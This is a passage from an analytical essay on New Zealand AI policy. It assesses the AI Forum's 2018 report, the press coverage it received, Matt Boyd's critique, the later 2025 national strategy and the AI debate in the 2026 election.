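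The report's survey found that 68% of respondents worried about AI making biased, unfair or inaccurate decisions, while only 15% of firms planning to use AI intended to set up some form of ethics committee. This gap may partly reflect company size, since nearly a third of the firms in the online survey had fewer than 20 employees, and companies that small rarely have committees. The Forum also introduced the 68% figure with a statement about what "most New Zealanders" thought, although its surveys had gone to businesses and other organisations with an interest in AI.

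### Safety, accountability and the case for waiting

The Forum wrote that if a driverless car crashes, the blame might lie with the passenger, the owner, the manufacturer, the company that wrote the software or the one that supplied the training data. It called for public debate without choosing between them. As a starting point, it offered three rules from Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, should disclose that it isn't human, and should not keep or reveal confidential information without approval from its source.

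On safety, the Forum wanted rigorous testing and ways to shut down defective systems. It suggested that AI systems should arguably go into use "as soon as they are just a little bit better" than the human alternative. This makes sense for road deaths, if someone has measured them properly. But a system can be better on average and worse for some people, as the face-analysis example shows.

The Forum was wary of regulating AI early, warning that new rules might have unintended consequences and harm New Zealand's competitiveness. It saw the common law's ability to adapt to new situations as a strength. But judges can adapt the common law only when someone brings a case. A person refused a loan by an opaque system may never learn that there is anything to contest, and people hurt in accidents mostly can't sue for compensation in New Zealand because the public accident compensation scheme (ACC)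 pays them instead.

In the report, the Forum criticised laws that held AI back. For instance, only humans could legally give personalised financial advice, which the Forum wrote was "stifling local innovation". After a consultation in which banks strongly supported an exemption, the financial regulator had agreed to allow automated advice from early 2018, with safeguards for consumers.

The Forum treated the possibility of superintelligent machines as a problem of public understanding. It cited the dispute between Elon Musk, who called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Mark Zuckerberg, who called such predictions irresponsible. The Forum said the debate might prompt useful talks between governments and companies but was continuing to "mystify AI". The debate may well have had that effect in New Zealand boardrooms in 2018, but that does not show Musk was wrong. The Forum limited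 itself to narrow AI and did not examine the reasons on either side.

### Māori views and data

The Forum covered Māori perspectives in a short text box, based on conversations with Māori leaders who advised on technology. It described these perspectives as fragmented, with little awareness of AI or consensus about it. The Forum considered data storage, ownership, access and security essential topics because knowledge is important in Māori culture and data has the same significance. It also mentioned Te Hiku, a Northland radio station that was building speech recognition for the Māori language.

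The same passage said that everything, including AI, has a life force, or *mauri*. It then reported that iwi (tribes) had "no real cultural considerations" because they operated like any commercial business. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the Forum did not attempt to do so. It expected Māori to be overrepresented in the jobs that AI would affect and called for their active engagement. Yet its data recommendations urged the government to release all public data and did not address who owns data about Māori. The only proposal to mention a Māori institution was to take AI education to places such as *marae*, the meeting grounds of Māori communities.

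Trust in AI remains low. The AI Forum reported in 2025 that 31% of Māori thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of all New Zealanders. Its Māori group was still developing a plan to give communities a representative voice.

### The legal priorities and the ethics group

The Forum asked for three legal reviews. One concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Twenty-two countries had called for new international law on these weapons, but New Zealand had not joined the call. The Forum suggested that the country consider taking a more prominent role in seeking a moratorium and a treaty. In 2021 the government adopted a policy of pressing for international bans and limits on such weapons.

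The report also called for a working group to consider how the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) should deal with accidents involving autonomous vehicles and machines. ACC still covers injuries regardless of fault, so a person hurt by a driverless car would not need to show who was to blame. But a no-fault payment doesn't settle who must fix the system to prevent another accident.

The third review was of copyright. Deloitte, a consultancy, had found that New Zealand law did not permit text and data mining, in which software analyses copyright works for patterns, or the use of such works to train AI. The Forum thought this put local firms at a disadvantage and asked for "flexible exceptions". Such exceptions would help companies that build AI, including some of the project's sponsors. The Forum did not discuss what writers and artists might lose if AI systems learned from their work.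 The government asked for views on data mining in 2018 as part of a wider copyright review, but as of 2025 the law still had no general exception for it.

For everything else, the Forum proposed a working group on ethics and society to investigate problems and set guidelines for good practice. It offered to run the group itself, as a "neutrally positioned" body with links to the Partnership on AI, an international association founded by large technology companies. In 2020 the Forum published voluntary principles for trustworthy AI.

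## The call for a national strategy and how it was received

The Forum grouped its recommendations into six themes, the last of which covered the ethics group and the legal reviews. The first was a national AI strategy, which the Forum wanted the government to write as part of a wider digital strategy. It argued that other countries were investing in AI according to a plan, while New Zealand had none.

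### The comparison with other countries

On its "key highlights" page, the Forum named seven countries that had "multi-million dollar national AI investment strategies". Its chapter on them gives these details:

| Country | What the Forum described | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A new AI institute and AI funding in the 2017 budget | CA$125 million |
| China | A 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | No sum given |
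| France | A strategy launched as the Forum was finishing its report | €1.5 billion over four years |
| Singapore | A national programme for AI research and uptake | SG$150 million over five years |
| South Korea | Research funding, prompted by a Google DeepMind program's defeat of a top Go player | About NZ$1.2 billion over five years |
| United Arab Emirates | A 2017 strategy and the world's first minister for AI | No sum given |
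| United Kingdom | Official reports on skills, data and guidance for business | No sum given |

Britain had money behind its AI plans. ZDNet's *New Zealand examining AI ethical framework and action plan* linked to a story about a British deal that could be worth close to £1 billion.

South Korea's funding comes to about NZ$23 a person. At that rate, New Zealand would have needed roughly $110 million over five years. The Forum did not make this calculation or suggest any other sum.

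The comparison showed that New Zealand was late, but it couldn't show that national strategies work, because most of the plans dated from 2017 or 2018 and were too recent to have produced results. The Forum's account of the United States even suggested that a country could do well without one, since American companies led the world in private AI investment although their government had no clear national strategy. The Forum's better argument was that New Zealand firms struggled to raise capital and that the country was too small to build global AI platforms.

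The report also pointed to the government's own use of AI, which it called "disconnected and sparsely deployed". New Zealand had nevertheless ranked ninth of 35 OECD countries for government AI readiness in 2017. Both can be true, since a government may have good data and skilled staff but leave each agency to work alone. Coordination would be a sensible and fairly cheap response to that.

### What the Forum asked for

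The Forum divided its request for a strategy into four actions:

- **Research:** a national structure to bring university teams together, perhaps modelled on the existing Centres of Research Excellence, which link researchers from several institutions.
- **Government:** coordinated use of AI across agencies, with the new Chief Technology Officer as its champion.
- **Investment:** more private money, through specialist funds and overseas capital.
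- **International links:** closer work with leading research institutions and companies abroad.

Ministers could act directly on research and the government's use of AI, but they had less control over private investment. The Forum relied partly on "a continued warming of sentiment" towards technology companies for that investment. The Forum also wanted AI to feature strongly in the national cybersecurity strategy, which the government had already begun to revise.

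Theme 2 was public awareness. The Forum wanted both more research into AI's effects and "narratives" about how AI could complement human skills instead of replacing them. These aims could conflict if the research found that AI was replacing people.

Theme 3 was adoption, for which the Forum proposed how-to guides, a national education programme for directors, training for small businesses and support for start-ups. Under Theme 4, it wanted more public data, local data sets for training AI, and "data trusts", which are agreements for sharing data safely between public and private organisations.

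Theme 5 was about talent. The Forum wanted more AI students, a trial of AI lessons in schools, recognised online courses and easier immigration for specialists. It cited a Wellington campaign, in which 48,000 people applied for 100 trips to job interviews, as a model for recruitment.

Putt reported that the Forum's evidence of a shortage was that only 85 of about 22,000 AI experts with PhDs worldwide were in New Zealand. But that is 0.4% of the experts, in a country with less than 0.1% of the world's people. New Zealand may still have had too few experts for its needs, but this count doesn't show that.

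Four of the 14 recommendations gave the Forum a role in public discussion, best practice, ethics or connecting New Zealand to international debate on labour policy. The recommendations contain no budget, deadline or measure of success. For example, the Forum asked universities to increase the number of AI students but did not say by how many.

### How the press reported it

Most news stories followed the Forum's summary closely. The Forum had rounded the top estimate of a $53.6 billion gain up to $54 billion, and both ZDNet and *Curran turns to Otago University for AI action plan* (NBR, 2018) used that figure. The NZ Herald rounded down, reporting a gain of up to $53 billion. None of the three gave the low estimate of $22.5 billion or mentioned the model's assumption about displaced workers.

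Putt's Computerworld story, headlined "New Zealand unprepared for AI", kept the warning about the survey sample but did not explain the assumptions behind the $54 billion figure. *NZ businesses seriously lagging behind on AI* (2018), from the public broadcaster RNZ, went further than the evidence in saying that local companies were well behind those in other developed countries. The Forum's international chapter compared government plans and did not measure how many firms used AI in each country.

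The Press ran the headline "AI apocalypse cancelled" on the report's jobs findings. The television channel TV3 had "Only 10 percent of jobs will be lost to AI", according to a May newsletter from the AI Forum of New Zealand (2018). TV3's claim was wrong because the 10% was a share of normal job churn, not of all jobs. The newsletter listed the story among the report's coverage without correcting it.

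Some coverage was barely independent of the Forum. The opening of InfrastructureNews New Zealand's *National AI strategy urgently needed, major report insists* (2018) repeats the Forum's press release, published on Scoop as *New Zealand seriously needs a national AI strategy*, almost word for word. In October, Pilcher (2018) was slightly more detached in *Can NZ catch the AI Express?*, calling the report the most comprehensive analysis to date but describing the $54 billion as the "supposed prize".

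### Matt Boyd's criticism

Matt Boyd of Adapt Research, a New Zealand consultancy, published the most detailed criticism, *A response to the AI Forum NZ's 'Shaping a Future New Zealand'* (2018), four days after the launch. Boyd called the report "an excellent piece of horizon scanning" and praised its readability, its account of other countries' strategies and its attention to autonomous weapons. Boyd also supported the proposed ethics group and agreed that the country needed to act urgently.

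Boyd's main objection was that the Forum had put the economy before society, both in the order of its chapters and in its reasoning. Boyd argued that a society should first decide what it values, and then which economic benefits it would give up to protect those values. Until it has done that, calls for "an ethical approach" to AI don't settle which uses to allow.

Boyd also thought the Forum was far too sure that AI would not cause mass unemployment. The argument for this was the longest in the report, and its conclusion "appears to be predetermined". Boyd suspected that it was meant to reassure people, since those who fear for their jobs are less likely to accept AI. Boyd did not predict mass unemployment, but wanted the government to prepare for the possibility, much as people buy insurance.

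The charge of overconfidence is fair, because the Forum's figures could not support such a firm conclusion. But Boyd went too far in saying that the Forum had found "no risk, nothing to worry about", since the Forum accepted that individual workers could be seriously harmed. Boyd also suggested that a safer conclusion would need no analysis at all, but a government needs some estimate of the risk to decide how much to spend on retraining or income support.

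Boyd explained why forecasts might fail by describing bacteria that double every minute and fill a jar in an hour. After 58 minutes, the jar is only a quarter full. AI would follow this pattern only if its progress or spread kept doubling. Boyd considered this a real possibility but did not try to prove it.

Boyd found several gaps in the report. It had very little on manipulation and disinformation, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, had been in the news since March. For example, the Forum had suggested that AI could help problem gamblers but did not mention that gambling sites could use it to lure them back. Boyd also wanted AI systems to reveal their goals and identify themselves as AI. The Forum had included a rule on identification, but only as a starting point for debate.

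The report also proposed no global body to manage AI's risks. Within New Zealand, Boyd wanted a permanent committee to monitor AI and warn of threats, perhaps with colour-coded risk levels. Like a fire alarm, its warnings would make it acceptable to act before the danger was visible. Boyd thought the committee should probably be independent of the technology industry, which conflicted with the Forum's offer to host the ethics work itself.

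Boyd's piece was the only response by a researcher on the newsletter's list. The rest were news coverage and a column by the business journalist Rod Oram. The Forum seems to have taken the criticism well, since it credited Boyd as a contributor to its next report.

### The minister's action plan

In her launch statement, *Government will move quickly on AI action plan* (New Zealand Government, 2018), Curran said that an action plan and an ethical framework were urgently needed. She said that New Zealand was "lagging behind comparable countries" in its work on AI's opportunities and risks. According to the NZ Herald, she said at the launch that the most important finding to her was that AI would not lead to mass unemployment. She also said the government would look at new legislation and regulation.

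As a first step, Curran sought advice on ethics and governance from the University of Otago. She told NBR that this needed no extra government spending because an existing grant from the New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust, would cover it. Other governments had put hundreds of millions of dollars into their plans. The Otago arrangement provided advice on law and ethics, but not the research network, investment funds or training that the Forum wanted.

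The Otago link also grew partly out of work that predated the report. The University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018) explains that in April, before the launch, its researchers had proposed an agency to oversee public bodies' predictive tools. The university then discussed the work with officials and set up a Centre for AI and Public Policy.

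The Forum had met Curran again by July, but she left office before delivering the action plan. In August 2018 the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, removed her from Cabinet and took away her digital services portfolio because she had failed to disclose a meeting with Derek Handley, an entrepreneur interested in the Chief Technology Officer job. Curran, who had backed the Forum's report, resigned from her remaining ministerial posts in September. The Forum had wanted the Chief Technology Officer to champion AI, but the government withdrew its offer of the job to Handley, paid him compensation and never filled the role. The government does not appear to have published the action plan.

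### From government algorithms to the 2025 strategy

The government did more about its own use of algorithms. In May 2018, Curran and the statistics minister, James Shaw, ordered a review of how agencies used them. In October, Stats NZ published the resulting *Algorithm Assessment Report*, which was based on what 14 agencies reported about their own systems. In July 2020 the government launched the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment by agencies to use algorithms fairly, openly and with human oversight.

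The review and the charter dealt with problems the Forum had raised, but the report probably wasn't their main cause. Immigration officials had already faced a public row over a data model used in deciding whom to deport, and ZDNet reported the minister's denial that it profiled people by ethnicity. That row and Otago's April proposal were directly about government algorithms, while the Forum mostly called for wider use of AI.

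The Forum tried again in September 2019 with a roadmap, *Towards our intelligent future*. One section is headed "New Zealand Shouldn't Wait for a National AI Strategy", and another, in the review of local developments, is headed "Inactivity in the Last 12 Months". NBR covered the release under the headline *If AI tech is a race, NZ isn't winning* (2019).

The roadmap also answered some criticisms of the 2018 report. Its chapter on national priorities put wellbeing before economic growth, as Boyd would have wanted, although the government had also just made wellbeing the theme of its budget. The Forum replaced its single adoption curve with rapid, medium and slow ones, and added sections on Māori wellbeing and data.

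The first national AI strategy finally appeared in July 2025, after a change of government. In the foreword to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science and technology minister, Shane Reti, wrote that New Zealand had been the only OECD country without one. It covers much of what the Forum had asked for, but often in a different form:

| The Forum's request in 2018 | The government's strategy in 2025 |
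|---|---|
| Coordinated AI research | A new public research organisation for advanced technology, including AI |
| Coordinated government use | A separate programme under another minister |
| More private investment | A new investment agency, easier investor visas and an existing 15% research tax credit |
| International links | A $12 million research programme with Singapore and other partnerships |
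| Help for small businesses | AI training for mentors and advisers who support over 5,000 firms a year |
| More public data | No specific action |
| More AI talent | Mostly general funding for tertiary education |

Much of this was not new money for AI. The $213 million for tuition and training subsidies was for tertiary education in general. The first $71 million for advanced technology research went to a platform working on superconductors, magnets and similar technologies. Like the Forum, MBIE set no target for adoption or date for judging success.

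The biggest difference is scope. The Forum wanted one strategy for business, government, research and society, while the 2025 document is mainly about getting private companies to use AI. MBIE called its approach "light-touch and principles-based", meaning that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights would apply to AI and be updated when needed. The approach fits the Forum's wariness of early regulation, but not Curran's plan to look at new laws.

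### Did the report influence the strategy?

There is little direct evidence that the 2018 report influenced New Zealand's first AI strategy. The strategy's list of eight references does not include the report, and its economic case uses a later Microsoft estimate of $76 billion. *New Zealand releases its first AI strategy*, a summary by the law firm Duncan Cotterill, traces the light-touch approach to a Cabinet paper of July 2024. By then, generative AI had made AI much harder for any government to ignore.

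The two documents share some ideas. The Forum expected New Zealand firms to build niche products on platforms developed overseas, and MBIE made nearly the same argument in 2025. Both blamed slow adoption partly on poor understanding and dystopian media coverage. MBIE had supported the 2018 research, so the ministry could have drawn the ideas from it, but they were also common in the industry.

The clearest continuity is in the relationship between the Forum and the ministry. The 2018 report opened with a map of New Zealand's AI organisations, and MBIE's *New Zealand's AI Strategy* (2025), the web version of the strategy, includes a similar map made in partnership with the Forum. The report probably helped the Forum become an organisation that officials turned to, but the case that it caused the strategy is much weaker, since the strategy took another seven years.

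The reactions in 2025 also resembled Boyd's criticism in 2018. In RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Lensen called the strategy "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues and argued for new legislation with proper enforcement. Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, wanted support for displaced workers and warned about AI surveillance at work. Simon Bridges of the Auckland Business Chamber welcomed the strategy, saying it would give smaller firms clarity and confidence.

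### The 2026 election

Coordination became an issue again before the general election of 7 November 2026. In September, academics called for a national AI office or institute (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*). The New Zealand Labour Party's *Election 2026* (2026) promised an Office of AI to coordinate work across government, with a senior minister accountable for it. This proposal is closer to what the Forum originally asked for than anything in the 2025 strategy, although Labour also wanted stronger rules and more control for creators over how their work is used.

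News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) reports that Labour's technology spokesperson said the party's plan would replace the strategy but could not say what the plan would cost. The Greens wanted an AI office that would grow into an independent commission, and public registers of government AI systems. National, which had led the government that wrote the strategy, intended to keep it and opposed a separate office. David Seymour, leader of its coalition partner ACT, saw no need for a new online safety regulator but wanted someone in government to monitor overseas developments, a small part of what Boyd had proposed in 2018.

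A month after the election, the policy had not yet changed. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) reported on 6 December that coalition talks were continuing and that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was assigning departing ministers' portfolios to acting ministers until a new government took office.
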